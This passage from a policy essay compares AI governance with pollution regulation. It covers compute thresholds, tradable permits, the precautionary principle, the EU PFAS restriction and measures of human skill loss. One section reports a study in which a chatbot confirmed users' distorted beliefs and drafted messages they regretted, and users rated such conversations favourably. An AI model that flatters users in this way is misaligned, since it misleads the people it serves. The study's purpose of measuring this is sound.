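A fixed cap on compute also gets weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, better methods have halved the compute needed for the same performance about every nine months. At that rate, developers could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model three years later with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, one-sixteenth as much. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted" for this sort of reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses training compute as its example of a regulatory measure that went wrong.

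Supporters reply that regulators can update the threshold, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that dangerous abilities will need less and less compute, which implies a lower threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the threshold so that only a few leading developers have to comply. Raising it would keep the rules cheap to administer, but increasingly capable models would fall outside them. That makes it the wrong choice for diffuse harm, most of which may come from ordinary models that many organisations use.

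Developers could also divide a large training run into smaller ones that each stay below the threshold, much as American agencies used to divide road and dam projects. Christoph accepts that this is a serious problem and relies on audits and penalties to deter it. The European practice of adding up all the compute used to make a model helps if the regulator can tell which runs contributed to the same model. That is harder with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. And fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

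Downloadable models are even harder to regulate. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable machines can run it, and a training permit doesn't limit how often they do. An inference cap would cover the largest users, but Bornstein and Bedi would exempt companies below a certain size. Ten thousand small firms running their own copies would be diffuse sources, like the farms around Chesapeake Bay, and neither proposal has a special rule for such firms.

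Keep the Future Human, a campaign against building superhuman AI, prefers a hard cap on the compute that goes into any model, along with a limit on how fast it can run. Nobody could buy the right to exceed either. These limits would be simpler than tradable permits to enforce against a few giant data centres, but they would do just as little to stop small models from taking over routine decisions.

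### Who would hold the permits

Permits go to whoever will pay the most, so a market could leave the richest developers with nearly all of them. Christoph worries that a few companies dominate AI, and proposes spending the auction money on countries with little influence over AI. Bornstein and Bedi expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling their spare allowances, but the most likely buyers are large companies, which would gain more computing. The assistance factor could penalise a monopolist, and a regulator could also limit how many permits one company may hold, though this would give up some of the savings from trading.

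*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a broader plan by Larsen and colleagues. Countries would cap their total production of robots and compute, auction tradable permits, and pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". The paper describes this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build. A narrow group would still own the machines, and everyone else would depend on the state for an income.

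A government could issue tradable permits for delegated decisions instead of compute, if it could count those decisions. Trading these permits would also create hot spots. Suppose an official takes a few minutes to decide a parking appeal, at a cost of $3, and several hours to decide a disability appeal, at a cost of $200. The disability office would save far more from each permit, so it would outbid the parking office. The city would stay within its limit, but officials would decide the parking appeals and software would decide the disability appeals, where a mistake can leave someone without the benefit they live on.

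The economists' remedy for sulphur would work here too. If a disability appeal used up 100 permits, the office handling those appeals would save only $2 per permit, and the parking office would outbid it. Scientists can estimate such ratios for sulphur from wind patterns and the number of people downwind, but the city would have to decide how many parking appeals one disability appeal is worth.

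## The precautionary principle and Europe's proposed PFAS restriction

A pollution tax or cap is easiest to set when scientists can estimate how much harm each extra tonne does. Governments often have to decide before scientists can make that estimate, and sometimes before scientists agree that there is any harm. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. Under all of them, scientific uncertainty alone does not justify delaying action to prevent serious harm. But the rules differ in what they require a government to do, and people who argue about precaution for AI often have different versions in mind.

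### No excuse, permission or proof

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a UN conference in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still decline to act because a measure costs too much or the damage would be minor.

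A stronger version of the principle treats uncertainty as a reason to act. EU food law, for example, lets regulators provisionally restrict a food when an assessment finds possible harm but the science is unsettled.

The strictest version of the precautionary principle requires sellers to prove that their products are safe. Medicines regulators work this way, and in the Wingspread Statement of 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners proposed extending the idea to other threats to health and nature. A similar burden of proof was decisive in the Dutch nitrogen cases, because farmers could get permits only if no reasonable doubt remained.

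Suppose one study links a food dye to a childhood illness and a second study finds nothing. Under the Rio rule, a minister can't dismiss the link just because it is unproven, but may decide that a ban isn't worth the cost. If the rule lets governments act despite uncertainty, the minister may ban the dye and defend the ban in court. If the rule requires the manufacturer to prove safety, the dye stays off the market until the manufacturer resolves the conflict.

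In February 2000 the European Commission published tests for precautionary measures. A measure should be consistent with what the government has done in similar cases and proportionate to the level of protection it has chosen. A total ban is therefore not always justified, though sometimes nothing else will work. Officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, including those that aren't financial. They should review the measure as the science improves, and may decide who has to produce the missing evidence. The Commission wanted regulators to consider case by case whether to require proof of safety, rather than adopt it as a general rule.

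### Chemicals that stay

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a family of about 10,000 synthetic chemicals, of which industry makes and uses more than 1,400. They repel water, grease and dirt and withstand great heat, so manufacturers put them in raincoats, frying pans, ski wax, medical devices and computer chips. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* explains that their carbon–fluorine bonds are among the strongest in organic chemistry. The chemicals break down extremely slowly, and journalists call them "forever chemicals".

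A simple model shows why persistence matters. If a factory releases an amount *e* into a lake each year, and a share *r* of what is already there survives from one year to the next, then the amount in the lake after *n* years is:

S = e(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If nothing breaks down, *r* is 1 and the amount is *n* × *e*. This table shows the result for a factory that releases one kilogram a year for 50 years and then stops.

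| Share that survives each year | In the lake after 50 years | Ten years after the releases stop |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 kg | 2 g |
| 99% | 39.5 kg | 35.7 kg |
| 100% | 50 kg | 50 kg |

If a factory halved its releases of a short-lived chemical, the amount in the environment would soon halve too, but halving its releases of a chemical that never breaks down would only slow the buildup. A permit that limits yearly releases can therefore work well for short-lived chemicals and fail for permanent ones, even if the factory obeys it.

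People take in PFAS mainly through food and water. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS ("forever chemicals")* (2026) lists cancer, reproductive problems, weaker antibody responses to some vaccines and higher cholesterol among the effects that researchers have linked to exposure. The auditors also criticised the EU's limits on PFAS in food. According to NewsIreland.EU's *Race to defuse EU forever chemicals 'bomb'* (2026), seven grams of anchovies or three eggs containing the maximum legal amount could put someone over the tolerable weekly intake.

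According to the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed this and later findings. Public research took decades to catch up, and by then the chemicals were in products and water supplies worldwide.

### One compound at a time

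Regulators began with the compounds they knew most about. In 2009, countries restricted PFOS, once common in stain repellents and firefighting foam, under a global treaty. They added PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, to the treaty in 2019. Manufacturers often switched to close chemical relatives. DuPont replaced PFOA with a compound it sold as GenX, and in 2019 the EU put GenX on its list of substances of very high concern.

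The auditors found that the EU takes five years on average to restrict one PFAS, and that manufacturers often replace it with another PFAS. At that rate, regulators handling fifty compounds at a time would need 140 years to restrict the 1,400 now in use, and chemists would invent more in the meantime.

EU chemicals law is supposed to prevent this through its "no data, no market" principle, a form of the rule that sellers must prove safety. The auditors concluded that for PFAS the principle had largely remained theoretical, because companies had not supplied enough information to assess most of the compounds' hazards. In practice, obscure compounds were legal because nobody had studied them. Canada's AI questionnaire has a similar flaw, since a team that doesn't know an answer scores as if the risk were low.

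### Restricting the whole family

In January 2023 the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed to restrict all PFAS that don't fully degrade, in all uses. Regulators usually leave a chemical on the market until they have built a case against it. This proposal would ban making or selling the chemicals except for uses the law exempted. The five countries still had to justify the restriction as a whole, but a company wanting to keep using PFAS would have to explain why it couldn't do without them.

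Most uses would have ended 18 months after the law took effect. Uses with no ready substitute would have got another five or twelve years, depending on how far off a substitute seemed. Medicines and pesticides were exempt because other laws cover their active ingredients.

Ian Cousins and other scientists argued in 2020 that the high persistence that PFAS share is enough by itself to justify treating them as one class. If a chemical doesn't break down, its concentration keeps rising as long as anyone releases it, and any harmful effect that scientists discover later will be almost impossible to undo. By their argument, a regulator doesn't need to know how toxic each of the 10,000 compounds is. But the law will then probably ban some compounds that would never have hurt anyone.

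Companies and others sent more than 5,600 comments in 2023, according to *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, a presentation by an official of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) (de la Flor Tejero, 2026). The five countries published a revised report in 2025, and two of the agency's committees then assessed it. In its opinion, adopted on 2 March 2026, the risk committee concluded that existing rules do not control emissions well enough and that exempted users should have to label their products, report their use of PFAS and follow a management plan for each site.

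The committee on costs and benefits supported a ban with exemptions for specific uses, but it couldn't decide whether the extra duties on exempted users were proportionate, and it worried about enforcement. After reading the comments, the countries had also added eight sectors, including printing, seals, machinery, explosives and military equipment, which neither committee had examined in detail. In its draft opinion, the committee on costs and benefits recommended exempting every use in those sectors until they were examined in detail.

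That committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the Commission is due to propose the legislation in early 2027. National governments will then vote on it, and most PFAS will remain unregulated under EU law until they do.

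The auditors published their report in the same week and urged the Commission to speed up. They found that the EU had started no other new PFAS restrictions since the five countries made their proposal, so the attempt to deal with everything at once has, for now, also halted the slower method. Some countries, including France, have passed their own bans rather than wait. The Commission replied that a restriction this complex needs "a measured pace" to survive a legal challenge. Worrying about a legal challenge is reasonable after the Dutch nitrogen programme, but the pace also means several more years of irreversible releases.

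### What industry says

Manufacturers object most strongly to including fluoropolymers, the solid plastics that coat pans and line chemical pipes. The molecules are too large to enter living cells, and industry scientists argued in a 2018 review that fluoropolymers meet accepted criteria for polymers of low concern. Makers of chips, batteries and hydrogen equipment add that they have no substitute for some uses and would need many years to develop one. They warn that if Europe bans the materials, production will move abroad and Europeans will import the goods.

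Rainer Lohmann and colleagues replied in 2020 that the finished plastic is only part of the problem. Factories have released smaller, more mobile PFAS while making fluoropolymers, and burning or dumping the plastic can release more. The objection about imports is weaker, because the restriction would cover goods sold in Europe wherever they were made, though inspectors would have to find the ones that break it. The auditors reported that a third of EU countries made no targeted checks for compliance with existing PFAS restrictions between 2020 and 2025.

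The argument about substitutes is a good reason for exemptions, but not for leaving PFAS in ski wax. The EU promised in 2020 to phase out all PFAS except where their use is "proven essential to society", in the words of CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. The committee on costs and benefits instead asked whether banning each use would be proportionate. A waterproof hiking jacket is hardly essential to society, but its maker could still argue that a ban would be disproportionate because the substitutes work badly.

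### Assumptions about small doses

Precaution also enters through the assumptions scientists make when they have no data. Suppose a dose of 100 units causes cancer in one animal in ten, and regulators want to know the risk to people who receive 0.1 units. No affordable experiment can detect an effect that small. If risk is proportional to dose and people react as the animals do, the exposure will cause cancer in one person in 10,000, or 1,000 cancers among ten million people. If doses below one unit are harmless, it will cause none.

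According to CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026), the risk committee assumes PFAS have no safe threshold, so any release could be harmful. American radiation rules have also assumed since the 1950s that no dose is safe, with harm rising in proportion to exposure. In May 2025 President Trump, citing no new evidence, ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider that assumption and adopt fixed limits. The forever-chemicals essay uses this example to argue that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions. It recommends that governments separate scientists' estimates of a risk from the political decision to accept it.

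A de minimis exemption for AI relies on a similar assumption. The invented city that reviewed only delegations of 1% or more in effect assumed that smaller ones did no harm, which nobody had tested either.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known case against strict precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts the Rio version but objects to any rule that forbids whatever might cause serious harm. Such a rule forbids every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk. For example, a regulator could not approve a new drug, because it may have dangerous side effects, or keep it off the market, because patients may die without it.

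Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to fear new and artificial things and to weigh losses more heavily than missed gains. For example, a campaigner may notice the PFAS in a heart implant but overlook the patients who need the implant.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in 2014 that a consistent regulator can avoid the trap by asking whether the precaution itself would create a threat as serious and as plausible as the one it prevents. If it would, the principle doesn't justify it. A ban on PFAS in ski wax easily passes this test, but a ban on PFAS in heart implants might not. The EU committees have been doing something close to this sector by sector, which takes years.

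Others apply strict precaution only to the worst outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that governments should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they can't estimate the probabilities, have relatively little to gain beyond what that option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable disaster under the alternatives. The threats also have to be realistic, because otherwise any imaginable disaster could justify a ban. PFAS in cosmetics arguably meet these conditions, but AI meets them less clearly because people could gain a great deal from it, including new medicines.

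Sunstein himself defended extra caution about catastrophic and irreversible harm in an article published the same year. He argued partly that people should be willing to pay to keep their options open. For example, a government might be able to adopt a technology now or wait a year. The technology has a 90% chance of bringing $10 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of doing $50 billion of permanent damage, so adopting it now is worth $4 billion on average. Waiting would reduce the benefits by $1 billion but reveal whether the technology is safe. The government could then adopt it only if it is safe, which makes waiting worth $8.1 billion on average.

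Either of two changes would make waiting the wrong choice. If the government could stop the damage after losing only $2 billion, adopting the technology now would be worth $8.8 billion. If a year's delay taught the government nothing and it then adopted the technology anyway, the delay would cut the expected value from $4 billion to $3.1 billion. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if the harm would be hard to reverse and someone uses the time to learn about it.

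### Counting false alarms

Even cautious precaution may be unjustified if regulators who act early are usually wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner investigated whether they are in a 2013 chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They found 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, meaning that a government had regulated a risk that later proved not to exist. They checked each case against the scientific evidence and the record of what the government did.

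Only four of the alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed were really false. In one, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine harmed some of them. The other three concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Most of the remaining alarms were about real risks, risks that scientists still disputed, or products that no government had regulated. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

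Their review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. But the 88 cases were accusations rather than a random sample of rules, so the review doesn't show that only 4 in 88, or about 5%, of precautionary rules are mistaken. A pointless restriction that no critic wrote about would not be among them. Some of the disputed cases may also turn out to be false alarms, since it takes much more research to show that something is harmless than to raise a suspicion. The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what the government restricted, since dieters would have lost less by giving up saccharin than patients would have by waiting for a drug.

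### A legal duty to regulate AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the most ambitious precautionary argument about AI, that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about the probability and that most experts who give warnings do not call extinction likely. But the probability is not zero, the loss would be total, and in a 2022 survey over a third of AI researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

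Druzin and colleagues' argument depends mostly on the right to life. Under the Rio rule, uncertainty doesn't excuse a government from acting, but the rule covers only cost-effective measures and doesn't by itself oblige a government to adopt any particular one. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Even if a court accepted their argument, it would have to decide how much regulation was enough, and no state has yet lost a case for doing too little about the risk of human extinction from AI.

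The right to life also applies poorly to gradual disempowerment, because people could lose influence over their governments and economies while living long and comfortable lives. But one of the dangers Druzin and colleagues describe does build up gradually. They warn that people may be unable to switch off a dangerous AI system if power grids, communications and finance have come to depend on it. Thousands of companies and agencies, rather than any single developer, create that dependence as they connect more systems and let their old ways of working lapse.

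### Pacing the frontier

The proposals of 2026 are more specific. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that using AI to build better AI could leave people less time to notice a problem. The letter relies on the Rio version of precaution. Its signatories did not claim to have proved that automated research will end badly, and a government can develop the means to slow it before deciding whether to use them.

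Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law for the most advanced developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. A developer with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

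A law that let officials block training before anyone had proved harm would follow the version of the precautionary principle in which uncertainty permits action. Whether it would also make developers prove safety depends on what happens when the tests are inconclusive. The official has to make the case if training may continue until it is stopped, whereas the developer has to if training needs approval to continue. As the dollar example suggests, the wait would be worthwhile only if evaluators could learn something useful in 60 to 90 days, and they would need to know in advance which results would justify extending it.

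Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can sometimes benefit from strict rules because they can afford lawyers and testing that smaller rivals can't. Anthropic would have an interest in how Congress wrote such a law, and so would the rivals whose leaders had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

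But an interested party can still be right, and the leading companies also have a reason to oppose a wait that applies only to the strongest models, because it would delay them and give others time to catch up. The risk of regulatory capture would be greater if the law also applied to small developers, or if companies chose and paid their own evaluators. The opposite danger is that companies keep evidence of harm to themselves. In the case of PFAS, DuPont's own toxicologists had early evidence of harm that no outsider had the right to see.

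Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on controlling models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, they argue that AI will transform society, but slowly, because people and organisations change slowly. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position needs only the Rio version of the precautionary principle, because a hospital that can still treat patients when its software fails is better off whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. It also comes closest to dealing with gradual harm. Its weakness is that nobody is required to act on it, and an employer saves money by cutting the staff who would make the organisation resilient, while everyone else bears the consequences.

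### Many safe models

A rule that applies only to dangerous models would miss most of the harm in the invented benefits office. All 200 of its delegations could use models that had passed every test. If none of the models could design a weapon or escape its operators' control, the regulator would have no reason under that rule to block any of them.

A compulsory wait would make little difference. If developers released a new generation every year, each one reached the office 90 days late, and the delays added up, the 200 delegations would take about 25 years instead of 20. That would help only if the city used the extra five years to choose which decisions to keep.

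The proposed PFAS restriction suggests a different trigger. Chemicals regulators kept falling behind because they assessed compounds one at a time, so they are now trying to regulate a whole class by a property its members share. For AI, the class could be uses that leave nobody able to do the work without the software, whichever model they run on. A ministry could still use AI to check a caseworker's arithmetic, but it would need an exemption before letting AI take over the last appeals that people still heard. The exemption would expire after a few years unless the ministry showed that it still needed one. The ministry would also have to keep a plan for going back to human hearings, much as exempted PFAS users would have to keep a plan for each site.

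Such a rule would still apply if people switched from one product to another, because the use would stay the same. It would also pass the Commission's tests more easily than a limit on all AI, since it would leave most uses alone and be reviewed regularly. But a laboratory can establish whether a compound contains the relevant bonds, while examining an office's software wouldn't show whether its staff still understood the work. Two offices could use identical software and differ completely in this respect. The forever-chemicals essay adds that small changes can alter how safe a model is, and that limits on systems that produce text and images can also restrict free expression. The objection about free expression mostly wouldn't apply to a law on official decisions, but it would apply to a law on chatbots that people use for news or company.

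Sunstein's objection applies here too. A claimant who waits eight months for a caseworker suffers a harm that software might have prevented, so the law can't treat human decisions as the safe default. Workload is also a problem. After more than five years, two expert committees still hadn't examined eight sectors with important uses of PFAS, which industry has made since the 1940s. A regulator that tried to judge every use of AI would fall behind within months. It would do better to start with a short list, such as benefit appeals, criminal sentencing and the supervision of power grids, and add to it as people learned which skills were disappearing.

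## Attempts to measure human control over AI and institutions

A regulator that wants to protect human skills needs to know which ones people are losing. Researchers have measured how users rely on chatbots, how often they hand over whole tasks, and how well some professionals work after they lose access to the software. These studies cover individuals much better than institutions, and hardly anyone has tried to add up the results.

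### What a usable measure needs

"Human control" is too vague to measure without first specifying what the measure is meant to protect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, places effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1. It defines agency as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, which excludes rights that people hold formally but cannot exercise. However, the paper offers the scale as conceptual shorthand and accepts that deciding which forms of influence matter is a value judgement. A single score also hides who has the influence, so a country run by ten ministers could score as well as one run by its voters.

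The measure also needs a baseline from before organisations adopted the software, because a shifting baseline would hide most of the loss. Organisations also have to count in the same unit. If one office counts a claim as a single decision and another counts each of the claim's eight checks, their counts can't meaningfully be added together.

Researchers can separate AI's effect from other causes by comparing offices that adopt it with similar offices that don't. Suppose experienced staff are retiring everywhere, and the share of claims that caseworkers can decide unaided falls from 90% to 70% in offices that buy AI software and from 90% to 82% in those that don't. The software then accounts for about 12 of the 20 percentage points lost. Researchers need to collect these figures while offices are still adopting the software, because once every office has it, there is no comparison group.

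The hardest requirement is to warn people early enough. An office might have 40 caseworkers who can decide a difficult claim alone. It needs at least 20, loses four a year, and takes three years to train a replacement. A warning at 20 would come too late, because the office would be down to eight before the first trainees were ready. The warning has to come at 32, or at 36 if the figures come out a year late. The office would reach 36 after one year, when few managers would see a problem.

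### A monitoring agency

Smuha proposed that the EU give this job to a public body, new or existing, modelled on the European Environment Agency. That agency works with national agencies and ministries to give policymakers and the public independent information on the state of the environment. An AI equivalent would track the effects of many systems on society's institutions over the short and long term, which no assessment of a single system can do.

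Such an agency would need something to measure. Smuha suggests breaking an abstract interest such as the rule of law into more concrete elements, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index and the European Commission did in its first *Rule of Law Report* in 2020. Both assess countries on their systems and policies. An agency could adopt their tested method and use their several years of past results as a baseline.

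These indices weren't designed to detect the effects of AI, though, and a country's score can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a new government sacking judges. An average can also hide important changes. If courts adopt software that raises their score for speed from 50 to 80 but lowers the score for people's ability to challenge a decision from 70 to 40, the average stays at 60. An agency would have to publish the component scores separately and add measures of its own, such as how often officials depart from the software's recommendations.

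### Indicators for whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues list indicators for the three systems they worry about. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content is still created by people, and how common and how deep relationships with AI have become. Their political indicators include AI's role in drafting policy and in the courts. They also include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

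They also want researchers to track how power moves between these systems, for example by measuring AI's part in lobbying. This would test for the feedback between domains that their argument relies on.

These indicators are all meant to measure society's influence, but so far they are proposals without results. Some would be easy to misread. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a sustained fall would stand out. But if GDP doubled from 100 to 200 units while labour's share fell to 50%, wages would rise from 60 to 100 units. Workers would be two-thirds richer but have less influence over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The indicator would detect this change, but readers would still have to decide whether it was bad. The growing complexity of legislation could also be misread as an effect of AI,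 although it began long before ministers could use chatbots.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no external reference point against which to measure them. They also leave open where the tipping points are, and how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. AI governance has no equivalent of the critical deposition value that Dutch ecologists calculated for bogs. Compute is easy to count, but the amount used doesn't show who makes the decisions.

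### A million and a half conversations

The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

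In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these distortions. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion and on risk factors such as emotional attachment and dependence. For example, a user who occasionally asks "should I send this now?" is rated mild, and one who outsources many decisions across different parts of life is rated severe.

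The most common severe type was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, the user wanted a belief confirmed and Claude confirmed it. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such severe cases. Around one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

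Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018%. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because users who regret something rarely return to tell the chatbot.

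The low rates are also sensitive to mistakes by the model that did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. I trust the differences between topics more than the exact rates, since occasional rating errors are unlikely to produce an 8% share.

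In the study's conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't claim to know why, and the mix of users leaving feedback may have changed over that period. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a problem for any measure based on user satisfaction and for any company that trains its models on such feedback.

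All of this concerns individual dependence, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to the larger process. They argue that before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams defer too much to AI, important work could drift away from human values. The study doesn't test that link, and it could miss the most consequential delegations. For example, if a bank's engineers used Claude to write software that replaced its loan officers, the conversations would look technical, and the study's filter would probably discard them.

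### Delegated tasks and lost skills

Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to counting delegation. In its September 2025 report, the share of conversations in which a user handed over a complete task with little further discussion had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use was automated under a broader definition that includes tasks where Claude works through feedback such as error messages. Among ordinary users, however, that broader share had fallen from 49% to 45% by November 2025.

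These figures are shares of the tasks given to one company's AI, not of all the work people do, so they can fall while delegation grows. Suppose an office uses AI for 100 tasks and fully delegates 40 of them. A year later, it uses AI for 1,000 tasks and fully delegates 300. The delegated share has dropped from 40% to 30%, but the number of delegated tasks has grown more than sevenfold. Measuring an organisation's delegation also requires counting the work done without AI.

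Studies of skill measure how well people perform when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This is one of the few results from real work rather than a test, but the researchers didn't assign doctors at random, and the later patients or workloads may have differed.

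Randomised trials deal with that problem on a smaller scale. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, although those who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who just took its code. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors who got deliberately wrong advice in half the cases were right about 73% of the time, against 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors. The tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement is called automation bias. All of the doctors had been trained to use AI, so training alone did not protect them from it.

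The three studies measure individual skill or dependence, and only the Polish one covers months of work. They make it plausible that an institution could lose the ability to check its software, but an institution can protect itself by rotating staff or keeping specialists. Individual results, such as the quiz scores of 52 programmers, are therefore not enough to determine a ministry's competence.

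### A test for the benefits office

One possible indicator for the invented benefits office is the share of its decisions that a person could understand, reverse and make without the system. A decision counts only if it meets all three conditions. This measures how much the office delegates to the system more directly than the share of decisions officials formally make, because an official can sign a decision without understanding it.

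The measure is easy to satisfy on paper. Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions a year. The software attaches written reasons to every one, the rules let caseworkers overturn any of them, and 90% are of a type that someone on staff is qualified to decide. The office would report a score of 90% even if its caseworkers approved 99% of recommendations, usually in under a minute. Smuha describes how this happens when a backlog is so large that a thorough review by an official becomes merely a source of delay.

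The approval rate alone wouldn't expose the problem. If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a careful caseworker who catches 18 of them approves 98.2%, and a careless one who catches none approves 100%, a difference of less than two points.

An inspector could instead test caseworkers on a random sample of closed cases, which puts no claimant at risk. The inspector would check whether they can explain the result from the file alone, notice and correct a recommendation that someone has changed to a wrong one, and decide the case with the software switched off. The score is the share of cases that pass all three tests. If caseworkers can explain 80% of the cases, would correct a wrong recommendation in half of those, and can decide 60% of the cases that pass both tests without the software, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%.

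The office also needs enough people. If it has 12 caseworkers who can each decide 250 claims a year by hand, they can handle 3,000 of the 10,000 claims, so the score can't exceed 30% however well they do on the test.

A low score doesn't prove that the software caused the problem, since the caseworkers may never have been able to explain a fifth of their decisions, so the office should run the same test before it buys the system. It should also expect people to game the test. Staff who know an inspection is coming will read files more carefully that week, and a manager could reserve the two best caseworkers for it. Choosing the dates and the staff at random would help.

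### Who holds the data

The office has the personnel records and the closed files. Its supplier may have the logs that show how long each caseworker looked at a recommendation before approving it. The AI developer has the conversations or requests, but usually can't tell what the customer's staff did next. An agency would need all three sets of records to see the whole process, and for a private employer it would also need a law allowing it to request them.

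Developers' data are the hardest for outsiders to obtain, partly for the good reason that people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a researcher. Sharma and colleagues addressed this by having a model write summaries that left out identifying details. They also published their rating instructions so that another developer could repeat the study on its own users. But a company that studies its own product decides what to ask and can end the research.

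### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

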